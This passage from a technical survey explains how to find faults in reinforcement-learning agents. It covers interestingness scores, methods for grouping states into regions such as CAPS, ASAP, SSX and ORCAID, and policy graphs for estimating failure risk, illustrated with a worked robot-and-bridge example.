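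| Familiarity | $1-\frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i,j}d(\hat s_i,\hat s_j)$, where $d$ is the distance between two models' predictions of the next state | 1 wherever the models agree |

Some of these measures don't capture what their names suggest. The bridge has the highest Value because the rescaling uses only states in the recorded runs, and the better route isn't among them. Riskiness calculated from probabilities is nearly the same as Confidence, as Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge, so a high score may just mean that the agent is sure. When there are only two outcomes, one at each end of the critic's range, Stochasticity is highest when the chance of skidding is 0.25 and falls to −1 at 0.5, the same score as when the outcome is certain.

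Which scores are available also depends on how the agent was trained. Of the three agents in *IXDRL*, only the one controlling Hopper had the ensemble of models needed to compute Familiarity, so the other two had no measure of epistemic uncertainty.

In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) used the scores to find patterns in a battle scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent starts with infantry, either Marines or Marauders, and has to destroy a command centre. By capturing other buildings, it can gain siege tanks or Banshees, aircraft that the defenders can't shoot down. It succeeded in 36% of 1,000 runs, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the rest.

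The agent gives separate orders to four types of unit, so five dimensions produced 13 scores per step. Sequeira and colleagues compared runs using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two sequences to line up similar moments, then grouped the most similar runs. Eight groups scored best on a standard measure of cluster quality, but one held a single run, so the team used seven.

| What happened in the runs | Mean Value | Mean Confidence |
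|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Marauders win siege tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 |
| Marines attack the command centre if the way is clear, or die attacking another building | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Marines win siege tanks and die in a further attack; the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 |
| Marines win Banshees, which destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| The same, but all the Marines die (3 runs) | 0.00 | 0.72 |
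| Marines capture both buildings, win siege tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 |

The three groups with siege tanks have the lowest confidence, and in all three the tanks wander without attacking the command centre. The agent is both unsure and wrong here, so a developer would know to train it more with tanks. But confidence doesn't expose every failure. The group in which Marines often die attacking a building has an average confidence of 0.31, close to the 0.36 of the group that wins with Banshees.

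To examine individual moments, Sequeira and colleagues also trained a model to predict each score from 529 features of the game, then used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features behind it. In one run, confidence in the Banshees dropped suddenly around step 85. The replay showed that the Banshees had turned away from the command centre while the ground units fought enemy infantry. The researchers suggest retraining the agent to keep its ground units out of such fights when it has aircraft, though they did not test this.

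In *IXDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio grouped 1,000 runs of Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Because the runs varied greatly in length, they compared each run's average scores, which discards the order of events. The quality measure was best with 14 groups, but they chose five as the best balance between the number of groups and their sizes.

In the largest group, 451 runs fail early, with few bricks destroyed. Another 190 runs end late in the game, when the agent can't hit the last few bricks, and these have the lowest average Value. In a group of 70 runs, the agent opens both sides of the wall and lets the ball bounce along the top. This group has the highest Value and also the highest Stochasticity, although the game has little randomness. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that rewards arrive when the agent's actions make no difference, so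 they look random to the agent.

The last group consists of 63 runs in which the agent loses a life in the same way, when the ball bounces off the right-hand side near the bottom. All the runs have the same score and length. A developer can reproduce this fault at will, but should count it as one problem, not 63. Someone had to watch the videos to identify the fault. Sequeira and Gervasio don't compare these groups with ones based on ordinary information such as the score and the number of lives left, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty measures contributed.

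## Grouping states into regions

A thousand state scores are too many for a reader to take in, so an analyst groups the states into regions and describes each region once. The analyst must first decide what the states in a region should have in common. Each choice gives a different grouping, even with the robot's five states.

| What states in a region share | The robot's regions |
|---|---|
| Fewest steps to the goal | bridge and lanes; junction and corridor; skid |
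| Positive or negative value | skid; everything else |
| Linked by the agent's own path | junction, bridge and skid; corridor and lanes |
| Value gap | junction; bridge; corridor, lanes and skid |

All four maps are correct. The first pairs each fault with a harmless state, and the second singles out the skid, which needs no repair. The third shows how the robot gets into trouble but puts both faults in one region. The fourth isolates the faults but puts the skid with the two safest places on the floor, and a reader would struggle to see why.

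Published methods mostly group states by other criteria: input features, the features the policy depends on, the network's internal activity, the agent's paths, or whether one simple rule can reproduce the agent's actions.

### Input features

CAPS, the method of Liu and colleagues, clusters the states with CLTree, an algorithm that scatters artificial points evenly over the state space and trains a decision tree to tell them apart from the real ones. The tree's boundaries fall where the real points become denser or sparser, so the leaves that hold mostly real points are the clusters. A user can move up the tree for fewer clusters or down for more detail.

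For each of its 500 or fewer timesteps, CAPS records the state, the action, the next state, the agent's estimate of the state's value, and the policy's entropy. Similar states don't always lead to similar actions or values, so Liu and colleagues include the action and the value in the clustering. They then choose the height of the tree that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big(\bar V(c)-\hat V(c)\big)^2+\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}H(c)+\lambda|C|$$

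Here $C$ is the set of clusters at that height, $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the states in cluster $c$, and $\hat V(c)$ is the value predicted from the clusters the agent moves to next. $H(c)$ is the entropy of the agent's actions across the cluster, and $\lambda$ is a penalty per cluster, which keeps the graph small.

The robot's thousand rollouts visit the junction, the bridge and the skid. If each is its own cluster, there is no value error or entropy, so the total is $3\lambda$. If the junction and the bridge form one cluster, its average value is 4.5 and its predicted value is 4.25. (The printed formula for $\hat V$ leaves out the reward earned on the way, but these figures include it.) The robot turns right in half of the merged cluster's states and goes forward in the other half, so the entropy is 1 bit. Averaged over the two clusters, the value error and entropy terms add up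 to about 0.53. The total is then about $0.53 + 2\lambda$, which is lower than $3\lambda$ if $\lambda$ is above 0.53.

No term in this total measures whether the agent's actions are good, so CAPS can put a mistake and a sound decision in the same cluster if the two states look alike and have similar values.

CAPS labels the clusters using simple statements about the environment that the user provides, such as "the car is moving fast". For each cluster, it keeps the statements that are true in more than a chosen share of the states. It joins two statements with "and" if they tend to be true together, and otherwise with "or". An earlier method kept only the statements that were true in every state, which left one Cart Pole cluster with no description. The CAPS label for that cluster isn't very informative either, since it allows the cart to be moving left or right.

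A threshold can also remove the most important fact from a cluster's label. If the robot's bridge and skid states form one cluster, "the robot is skidding" is true in 200 of the cluster's 1,200 visits, or 17%. A threshold of one half would drop skidding from the label.

### Features the policy depends on

In *ASAP*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023) group states by how much the policy depends on each input feature. They object to clustering by value because most readers have no intuition for what a state value means, and to clustering by action because explaining an action by a cluster defined by that action is circular.

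ASAP trains two small networks together. The first takes a state and gives the probability that it belongs to each region. The second turns these probabilities into an attention map $g$, with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature. ASAP then builds a masked state $\hat s$, in which features with low attention move towards their values in a baseline state $s_0$:

$$\hat s=g\odot s+(1-g)\odot s_0$$

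The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. The baseline is the state where an episode starts, which in Mountain Car is position −0.5 and velocity 0. Suppose the car is at −0.3 with a velocity of 0.04, and its region has attention 0 for position and 1 for velocity. The masked state then has position −0.5 and velocity 0.04. If the policy gives nearly the same action probabilities for both states, the car's position has little effect on the policy's choice of action there.

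Training keeps the change in these probabilities small. It also penalises large attention values and splitting a state between several regions, so all the states in a region end up with nearly the same map.

In Mountain Car, one of the five regions contains states where the agent accelerates left based on velocity alone. Another contains states with no attention on either position or velocity. The agent acts there much as it does at the start, so replacing the feature values with their starting values changes nothing. Zero attention therefore doesn't mean that the agent would act the same way in every state. Using a baseline other than the starting values would change the attention maps, and possibly the regions.

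Bekkemoen and Langseth tested how well the regions capture the agent's behaviour. They gave each region its most probable action and let the regions play in place of the policy. For comparison, they used k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, to group the same states by other information. These are the average scores over 100 episodes:

| States grouped by | Mountain Car | Cart Pole | Acrobot | Flappy Bird |
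|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | −200 | 44 | −500 | 2 |
| State value | −200 | 9 | −500 | 2 |
| Activity of the last hidden layer | −114 | 201 | −89 | 2 |
| Attention (ASAP) | −133 | 500 | −96 | 458 |
| *Original policy* | −114 | 500 | −73 | 480 |

Scores of −200 and −500 mean that time ran out in every episode. Grouping by value does worst, which makes sense because two states can have the same value but need opposite actions. Grouping by hidden activity beats ASAP on two tasks but fails completely in Flappy Bird, where the bird has to flap at exactly the right moments.

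The comparison somewhat favors ASAP, because its training explicitly preserves the action probabilities and k-means doesn't. Bekkemoen and Langseth also chose the number of regions by inspecting the results of several runs, apparently runs of ASAP. Still, the table shows how much the choice of information matters when the states and the number of regions are the same.

### The network's internal representation

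An agent can represent two states similarly even when they look different. If the states produce similar activity in the network's hidden units, they can go in the same region.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pvarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, studied how to group states by meaning in games that generate a new level for each episode, so states with the same meaning rarely share the same pixels. They add a clustering module to the agent and train the two together. A small network compresses the agent's internal features to two numbers, keeping similar states close together. The module also learns eight points in this two-dimensional space and assigns each state to the cluster of its nearest point. The policy then receives the cluster's number as an extra input.

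This design can't explain an already trained agent. The developer has to train a new one with the module, but in the games tested, the new agent's scores were close to an ordinary agent's.

In Ninja, the agent jumps across ledges to reach a mushroom at the far right. In one cluster, it walks along a ledge before jumping to a higher one. In another, it prepares to jump to a ledge at the same height or lower. In a third, it approaches the right-hand edge and touches the mushroom. Zhang and colleagues looked for an episode that didn't fit the usual meaning of its cluster. They found one in which the agent stayed in the third cluster with no mushroom in sight, walking back and forth on a ledge for a long time. They concluded that the agent wrongly reacts to the wall on the right instead of the mushroom.

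Zhang and colleagues also argue that such agents group states by meaning on their own. Their evidence for this is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the module's training pulls states in the same cluster closer together. When they plotted the features of an agent without the module, no clear clusters appeared, so the clusters may result as much from the module as from the agent.

They also report that their map stays the same when the random seed changes, whereas t-SNE, a popular visualisation technique, produces a different plot with each seed. This is expected, because a trained network always maps the same state to the same point. The test doesn't show that a second agent, trained from scratch, would have the same eight clusters.

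The clusters become chaotic when the policy is far from optimal. This seriously limits their use for finding faults, because a developer is most likely to need help with such a policy.

### Paths the agent takes

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states that the agent is likely to travel between. Their method, Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), defines the length of a step from $s$ to $s'$ as minus the logarithm of its probability under the policy. A step with probability 1 has length 0, the robot's skid from the bridge has length −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6, and a step the agent never takes has infinite length. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps, so the shortest path between two states is also the most likely one.

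SSX converts these path lengths into coordinates for each state, using a technique called spectral clustering that places well-connected states close together. It then looks for the regions $\Phi$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\Phi}\sum_{s\in\Phi}\big[(s-c_\Phi)^2-\eta\,C(s,\Phi)\big]$$

Here $s$ stands for the state's coordinates and $c_\Phi$ for the centre of the region. $C(s,\Phi)$ counts the most likely paths out of the region that pass through $s$, and $\eta$ is the weight given to this count. A state on many of these paths therefore tends to belong to the region, even if it has few other connections there. In each region, SSX then picks "strategic states", which lie on many of the paths out and are far from one another.

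In Four Rooms, the agent moves through a grid of four connected rooms to a goal in one corner. Without being given the floor plan, SSX finds four regions that match the rooms almost exactly and identifies the doors as strategic states. Grouping the same states by action instead gives patches of "up", "down", "left" and "right" scattered through all the rooms.

For the robot, this kind of grouping would put the junction, bridge and skid in one region and the corridor and lanes in another, if we leave out the goal. The map separates the junction from the corridor, although they are next to each other, because the robot never turns left. After a repair, the robot would come back from the bridge and take the corridor, so the bridge, junction, corridor and lanes would form one region and the skid would be alone. The change is informative, but a developer can't compare a region's scores before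 and after the repair unless she keeps the old boundaries.

SSX requires the most likely path between every pair of states, which is impractical to compute in large environments. In those environments, it uses only states within a few moves of a chosen start, such as six moves in a game about finding a key and eight in a small version of Pac-Man. Luss and colleagues therefore call the method local, although it covers the whole policy in Four Rooms. To describe a large policy, the analyst would have to repeat the process from many starts, and the description would still omit states far from all of them.

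### One simple rule per region

An analyst can also define a region as a set of states in which one short formula reproduces the agent's actions. This definition suits agents with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to accelerate. The formula is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* uses a Voronoi partition, in which every state belongs to the nearest of a set of chosen points. The method starts with one point and one linear rule trained to copy the agent. At regular intervals, it replays a run and checks the rule's error. If the average error in a region passes a limit at a state far enough from the region's point, that state becomes a new point with its own rule. Less often, the method merges neighbouring regions whose rules have nearly the same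 weights.

One test used a square room, one unit wide, with the goal in the bottom left corner and a pit in the middle. The best result had 13 regions. In the region around the point (0.407, 0.150), the horizontal action is $3.175y-1$ and the vertical action is $-4.127y-0.71$. At that point these give −0.52 and −1.33, and the second is raised to −1, the minimum allowed, so the agent moves left and down, towards the goal. A reader can check this by hand, which they couldn't do with the original network.

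According to the abstract, the rules match or slightly outperform the original policy. That is true in Mountain Car, where the average total was 93.53 for the rules and 93.48 for the policy. But in the room with the pit, the average fell from 16.6 to 12.7 over 85 repetitions of the method. About 13% of the runs were outliers with an average of −8, and the rules fail to avoid the pit from several states around it. An analyst who looked for faults in the rules instead of the agent would report falls into the pit that the agent mostly avoids.

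Copying errors matter most where they lose reward, so *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the agent's critic to decide where to add regions. For every state far enough from its region's point, the critic estimates the value of the action the rule would take. The method selects the states with the lowest estimates, groups them with k-means, and puts new points at the centres of the groups.

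A low estimate can come from a bad rule or a bad state. Suppose a rule wrongly sends the robot back from the bridge. Under the robot's own policy, going back is worth 3 and going forward is worth 5, so the copying error loses 2. At the skid, every action is worth −10, so no rule can lose value there. The method would still select the skid first because its estimate is lower. Subtracting the value of the rule's action from the value of the agent's own action would be better, since this gives 2 on the bridge and 0 at the skid.

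Voronoi regions are also hard to describe in words, because each boundary depends on all the surrounding points. Decision trees have more readable boundaries, but an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time and has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses an oblique tree, which can replace the whole staircase with one test of a weighted sum of features, such as whether position plus ten times velocity is below 0.2.

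ORCAID first runs the agent and groups the visited states with k-means. It then picks the centres at random with equal probability, adds a little noise to create new states, and records what the policy does in each. This stops the busiest places from dominating the explanation. To split a set of $N$ states into a left part $L$ and a right part $R$, ORCAID tries many random boundaries and scores each one by

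$$\ell=\frac{|L|}{N}\,\mathrm{MSE}_L+\frac{|R|}{N}\,\mathrm{MSE}_R$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_L$ and $\mathrm{MSE}_R$ are the mean squared errors of separate linear rules fitted to each side. If the best random boundary isn't good enough, an evolutionary search adjusts it. The method then drops features that hardly affect a rule and merges similar neighbouring regions. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that on nine control tasks, ORCAID's rules copied the policy more accurately than existing methods did and had fewer parameters.

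All these methods search for places where the agent's behaviour is simple, but simple behaviour can still be wrong, as the robot's is. Many small regions close together show only that the policy is complicated there. ORCAID's regions also don't show where the agent goes next, because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues deliberately limit their method to single decisions.

### From clusters to a fault

Few studies then use the regions to look for something the agent does badly. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, do this for a version of Mountain Car in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. They ran a trained agent to the goal from each of 100 starting states, on an even grid of positions and velocities, and recorded the activity of the policy network's 64-unit second-to-last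 layer at every step.

They reduced these 64 numbers to 13 with PaCMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together and preserve the overall layout of the data. They then used TRACLUS, an algorithm for grouping paths such as hurricane tracks. TRACLUS cuts each run into segments where its direction changes quickly, then compares the segments by distance and angle. A segment with enough neighbours within a distance $\epsilon$ forms the core of a cluster, and its neighbours join it. TRACLUS treats any remaining segments as noise. Because the clusters contain pieces of runs rather than single states, each can represent a manoeuvre.

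Clustering with PaCMAP gave 42 clusters. Without it there were only 17, and some mixed several kinds of behaviour. One contained at least three, including accelerating right while moving right and accelerating left while moving left.

Remman and Lekkas then examined the states where the car has barely enough energy to reach the goal directly. In one cluster the agent accelerates right, which they interpret as an attempt to drive straight to the goal. One run that starts there reaches the goal directly. In another, which starts at position −0.35 with a velocity of 0.028, the agent accelerates right, then goes back left to gain speed. They suspected that it should have gone left immediately. As mentioned earlier, forcing one step to the left in this run raised its total from 17 to 22, and the car arrived five steps sooner.

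In the second suspicious cluster, the agent switches the direction in which it accelerates. A steadier push, with three forced steps to the right starting at rest from position −0.7, raised the total from 37 to 41.

The clusters helped by showing side by side runs that began similarly but ended differently. But deciding which run contained the mistake, and what the agent should have done instead, required knowledge of the car's energy. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that in a task this simple, someone could have found the problem using domain knowledge alone.

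Each correction was tried from only one starting state, which doesn't show that the whole cluster is at fault. Showing that would require forcing the same action from many states in the cluster. Forcing actions in clusters that don't look suspicious would also be necessary. If a random change helps just as often there, the clusters didn't help locate the fault.

They also interpreted mixed clusters inconsistently. They blamed the clustering when one of the 17 clusters contained several behaviours, but took the same thing in one of the 42 as a sign that the policy was confused. Either explanation could be right in both cases, and only a test of the agent can show which is.

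### Choices that change the map

Every method in this section depends on settings that someone has to choose, and a different choice can move, merge or remove a region.

The distance between two states depends on how their features are scaled. In Mountain Car, position covers a range of 1.8 and velocity a range of only 0.14. With raw values, two states with the same position are therefore close together even if the car is moving fast to the left in one and fast to the right in the other. ORCAID rescales continuous features to run from 0 to 1, which solves this problem but assumes that the full range of each feature is equally important.

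**Number of regions.** A common guide is the silhouette score. For each state, let $a$ be the average distance to the other states in its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and a state with $a=1$ and $b=4$ scores 0.75. The analyst calculates the average for several numbers of clusters and takes the highest. However, the score needs at least two clusters, so it can't tell her that all the states belong together. The method of Deproost and colleagues uses it to place new points and therefore always divides the selected states, even if they form a single group.

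People often overrule the score, as Sequeira and Gervasio did with their Breakout runs, or don't use one. Luss and colleagues chose a number of regions that people could understand. Zhang and colleagues chose eight clusters so that most would have a single meaning, though a few still had two. In the Voronoi methods, the minimum distance between points indirectly limits the number of regions. In a two-dimensional space, doubling this distance leaves room for about a quarter as many.

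**Dimension reduction.** Hidden units often duplicate each other. If ten units respond to speed and one to position, speed counts ten times as much in the squared distance. Remman and Lekkas found that several of their 64 units were constant or closely related to others, which is a good reason to reduce them. But they chose to keep 13 dimensions using a threshold set by trial and error, and they tuned PaCMAP by choosing the plot that separated the data most clearly. This favours maps with clearly separated groups, even if the agent's behaviour doesn't divide that way.

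The reduction also changed $\epsilon$, which TRACLUS sets from the data, so the increase from 17 to 42 clusters results from the whole procedure. Smaller clusters are also usually less mixed. Remman and Lekkas only hypothesize that PaCMAP helps.

**Noise points.** TRACLUS left many segments unclustered. Remman and Lekkas assigned each one to the cluster with the nearest segments, and repeated this until nothing changed. The map then covers every run, but the leftover segments are the agent's least typical behaviour, and a rare fault could easily be among them. An analyst looking for faults should list these segments separately and test some before adding them to clusters.

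Sometimes two maps fit the data equally well, and no choice of settings resolves the tie. This happens when an analyst groups recordings by the policy that could have produced them, for example because a log mixes two versions of an agent. Suppose she has four recordings, each of a single decision. Two are from the junction, where one robot turns left and another turns right. The other two are from the lanes, where one robot takes the upper lane and another takes the lower.

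| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| First grouping | left, upper lane | right, lower lane |
| Second grouping | left, lower lane | right, upper lane |

In both groupings, each robot has a consistent policy that explains its recordings perfectly. More recordings of single decisions wouldn't show which grouping is correct, but a run that turned left and continued to the lanes would, because it would show the same robot making both decisions. With eleven such states and no runs connecting them, there would be $2^{10}=1{,}024$ equally good groupings.

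An analyst can measure how much her map depends on these choices by making another with different settings and comparing the two. The Rand index, a simple measure of agreement, is the share of all pairs of states that both maps put in the same region or both put in different regions. The robot's five states form ten pairs. The map based on the agent's path and the map based on the value gap agree on five of them, so the index is 0.5. A suspicious region that appears under most reasonable settings deserves more trust than one that appears under a single setting.

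### Bad pockets inside good regions

The analyst usually gives each region an average score. CAPS, for example, shows the average failure probability of the states in each cluster. If the robot's bridge and skid share a cluster, that cluster contains 1,000 visits with a failure probability of 0.2 and 200 with a failure probability of 1. The average is 0.33, which is wrong for every state in the cluster.

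An average can also hide a fault. Suppose that in one region of 1,000 states, the agent loses 30 in each of 20 states and nothing in the others, so its average loss is 0.6. In a second region it loses 1 in every state, so the average is 1. A developer who starts with the highest average loss would examine the second region first, although the first contains 20 states where the agent loses thirty times as much.

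Scores that can be negative may also cancel out when averaged. The one-step advantage of the other action is +3 at the junction and −2 on the bridge, so the average is 0.5. A reader would think almost nothing was wrong, although both decisions are mistakes.

The analyst should therefore report the share of states above a chosen loss as well as the average. In the example, the loss exceeds 10 in 2% of the first region's states and in none of the second's. The largest loss in each region is a less reliable guide because, when estimates are noisy, it is often the result of a large overestimate.

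If the scores in a region vary widely, she can divide it again using the scores. A regression tree does this while keeping the boundaries readable. It tries each feature and threshold and keeps the split that makes the scores within each side most similar. Suppose the robot could arrive on the bridge at different speeds, and among 100 such states it loses 10 reward in each of the 20 fastest and none in the rest. The average loss is 2 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 10² = 16. Splitting on floor colour leaves the variance at about 16, while splitting the fast states from the slow ones reduces it to 0. The tree therefore splits on speed, and the developer learns that the robot loses reward when it arrives too fast. Topin and Veloso's policy graphs also split regions by a number, the agent's estimate of value.

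Clustering by score works best when the analyst wants to find faults and her scores are fairly accurate. When she wants to explain what the agent generally does, regions based on paths or internal activity are better, since states with the same loss may have nothing else in common. She can also combine the two, using paths to define the main regions and a regression tree to look within them for smaller groups of states with similar scores.

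With noisy scores, the tree will also find regions of loss that don't exist, just as noisy averages produce false losses in single states. To rule these out, the analyst can draw the boundaries using half of her states, then measure the loss in each region with fresh rollouts from the other half. The loss will shrink to around zero in the false regions but remain in the real ones.

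## Analysing how the agent moves between regions

The analyst builds a policy graph to show how the agent gets into bad regions, which a list of those regions doesn't show. The graph's nodes are the regions, and each edge gives the probability that the agent moves from one region to another in one step. On the robot's floor plan, the skid is the worst place, but the agent makes the decisions that lead there at the junction and on the bridge.

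### Counting transitions

The analyst takes a set of rollouts, replaces every state with its region, and counts the moves. If the agent went $N_{ij}$ times from region $i$ to region $j$, the estimated probability of that edge is

$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{ik}}$$

Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor used a matrix of this kind in *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) to describe how an Atari-playing network moved between clusters of its internal states. For the robot, a thousand rollouts contain 1,000 moves from the junction to the bridge, 800 from the bridge to the goal, 200 from the bridge to the skid, and 200 from the skid to a fall, so the estimated transition probabilities are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 1.

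The estimated skid probability has a standard error of about 0.013 after 1,000 crossings and 0.04 after 100. With only 100 crossings, the true probability could plausibly lie between 0.12 and 0.28. Regions that the agent rarely enters have few departures to count, and these are often the regions a developer most wants to understand.

A graph built only from the robot's own rollouts omits the corridor and the lanes. If the analyst starts some rollouts in the corridor, both appear with a path to the goal, but no edge leads into them from the junction. A part of the graph that has no edge leading in, and where every run succeeds, deserves a closer look. But she can't learn from the graph that a left turn would lead to the corridor, because it contains only the agent's own choices.

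Some graphs also label each edge with an action. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, describe each state with simple true-or-false statements and count how often each action and next state occur together. This splits the entropy of a node into a part due to the agent and a part due to the environment:

$$H(i)=-\sum_a P(a\mid i)\log_2 P(a\mid i)\;-\;\sum_a P(a\mid i)\sum_j P(j\mid i,a)\log_2 P(j\mid i,a)$$

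On the bridge, the action part is 0 because the robot always goes forward, and the outcome part is 0.72 bits. If the junction and the bridge share a node, the action part becomes 1 bit, as in the CAPS example. An analyst could mistake this for indecision, but the robot always does the same thing in each place, and the whole bit comes from grouping the two places together.

### Loops, traps and the risk of failure

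Many loops in a policy graph are harmless. A walking robot, for example, repeats the same few postures with every stride. A loop is a fault when the agent makes no progress in it. Correcting only the robot's decision on the bridge would create such a loop. The graph would then have an edge of probability 1 in each direction between the junction and the bridge, so the robot would never leave the two.

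Standard graph algorithms can list all traps, meaning sets of regions that the agent can enter but not leave. A set that the agent can leave will also look like a trap if no recorded rollout includes an exit. If the agent stayed inside on all 100 recorded moves, the chance of leaving could still be as high as 3% per move.

A bottleneck is a region that every route between two parts of the graph passes through. Every route from the junction to a fall crosses the bridge, so removing the bridge from the graph removes all the falls. In a larger graph, the analyst can delete one region at a time and see how far the probability of failure drops. Bottlenecks are natural places for a safeguard, except those like the skid, where it is too late to intervene.

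To calculate the probability of failure, she separates the regions where an episode continues from the ways it can end. Let $M_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from region $i$ to region $j$, and $E_{ik}$ the probability that the episode ends at the next step with outcome $k$. Let $B_{ik}$ be the probability that an agent now in region $i$ eventually ends with outcome $k$. The agent either ends at once or moves to another region and ends from there, so

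$$B=E+MB,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad B=(I-M)^{-1}E$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With rows for the junction, the bridge and the skid, and columns in $E$ for the goal and a fall, the robot's matrices are

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0.2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad E=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.8&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad (I-M)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0.2\\0&1&0.2\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.8&0.2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

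The right-hand column of $B$ gives the probability of a fall, which is 0.2 from the junction, 0.2 from the bridge and 1 from the skid. To find the probability of reaching a region that isn't an ending, the analyst deletes the region's outgoing edges so that it counts as an ending.

The inverse matrix is useful by itself because its entries are the expected numbers of visits. An episode that starts at the junction contains on average one visit to the junction, one to the bridge and 0.2 to the skid. Multiplying these numbers by the average rewards per visit (−1, 7 and −10, respectively) and adding the results gives −1 + 7 − 2 = 4, the value of the junction under the robot's policy.

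The inverse doesn't exist if the graph contains a trap. The half-repaired robot, for example, is trapped shuttling between the junction and the bridge, so its equations have no unique solution. The analyst has to find the traps first and treat each one as an ending.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compute the same kind of probability by adding up the probabilities of all paths that lead to a target. They use it to describe what an agent is trying to do in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. A user proposes a goal, such as delivering soup, and the graph gives the chance that the agent will achieve it from each state. In one state, the chance of delivering soup was 0.82. Where the chance exceeds a threshold the user chooses, they say the agent intends to achieve the goal. With a lower threshold, they can explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the explanations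 are wrong.

Their algorithm works backwards from the target and usually drops contributions below 1 in 10,000. This hardly matters for a common outcome, but it can hide a failure that the agent can reach by many unlikely routes. For example, the algorithm could completely miss a 5% risk made up of a thousand routes with a probability of 0.00005 each.

You also can't tell from the graph whether a strange habit is a fault. In one kitchen, an agent often carried out the cooking steps but never delivered any soup. The two cooks in this kitchen work in separate areas and do best when one cooks and the other serves, so the agent may have specialised, or there may be a serious gap in its training.

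### When the current region isn't enough

The matrix formula assumes that the next region depends only on the current one. The robot's states have this Markov property, but regions made from them may not.

Suppose the analyst merges the junction and the bridge into one region and records 100 episodes. They contain 200 visits to the region. After 100 of these the robot is still in the region, after 80 it reaches the goal, and after 20 it skids. The edges are therefore stay 0.5, goal 0.4 and skid 0.1. An agent can stay any number of times before leaving, so the probability that it eventually skids is

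$$0.1+0.5\times0.1+0.5^2\times0.1+\dots=\frac{0.1}{1-0.5}=0.2$$

This is correct, but the timing is wrong:

| Steps before leaving the merged region | Graph | Robot starting at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 25% | 0% |

According to the graph, half the robots leave after one step, but none actually do. This error would badly mislead an operator who used the graph to decide how soon to react. The average of two steps is correct in both columns.

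The formula gives the correct risk for any grouping, even one that puts the whole floor in a single region. Over complete episodes, the number of times the agent enters a region or starts there equals the number of times it leaves or ends there. The recorded visit counts thus satisfy the equations that the matrix formula solves, and the formula returns the recorded number of falls. This means that agreement between the graph and the overall failure rate of the same rollouts is no evidence that the regions are well chosen.

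The estimated risk for particular states can still be wrong. Suppose the analyst merges the corridor and the bridge into one region and starts 100 episodes in each. From this region, 100 robots move on to the lanes, 80 reach the goal and 20 skid, so the edge to the skid has a probability of 0.1. The graph therefore gives both places a risk of 0.1, but the true risk is 0 in the corridor and 0.2 on the bridge. If she started 300 episodes in the corridor and 100 on the bridge, the estimate would fall to 0.05, even though the agent hadn't changed.

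Merging is safe for any mix of starts if all the states in a region have the same probability of moving to each region. For every pair of states $s$ and $s'$ in region $i$, and for every region $j$,

$$\sum_{u\in j}P^{\pi}(u\mid s)=\sum_{u\in j}P^{\pi}(u\mid s')$$

where $P^{\pi}(u\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent moves from $s$ to $u$ in one step. The two lanes pass this test, since both lead straight to the goal. The junction and the bridge fail it, because the robot always stays in the merged region from the junction and never does from the bridge.

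In a large problem the analyst can't check every pair of states, but she can split a region's departures by what happened before them. In the merged junction and bridge, robots on their first step stay 100 times out of 100, and robots on their second step stay 0 times. A large difference like this shows that the region combines states from which the agent moves differently. The check can't reveal such differences in the merged corridor and bridge, because all the episodes begin there and there is no earlier history to split by. She has to compare departures by a feature of the state instead, such as the robot's position.

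She can repair the graph by splitting the region, or she can keep the region and make each node a pair of the current and previous regions. But with 20 regions, the second option gives up to 400 nodes, and the counts for all of them have to come from the same rollouts.

### Graphs of Atari play

*Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), the first work on such graphs for deep networks, offers a simpler partial remedy for the timing error. It counts only moves to a different region and records the average length of stay separately. For the merged junction and bridge, this correctly gives probabilities of 0.8 for the goal and 0.2 for the skid, and an average stay of two steps. The method can't correct the merged corridor and bridge, where the error is in which way the robot leaves. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not necessarily Markovian.

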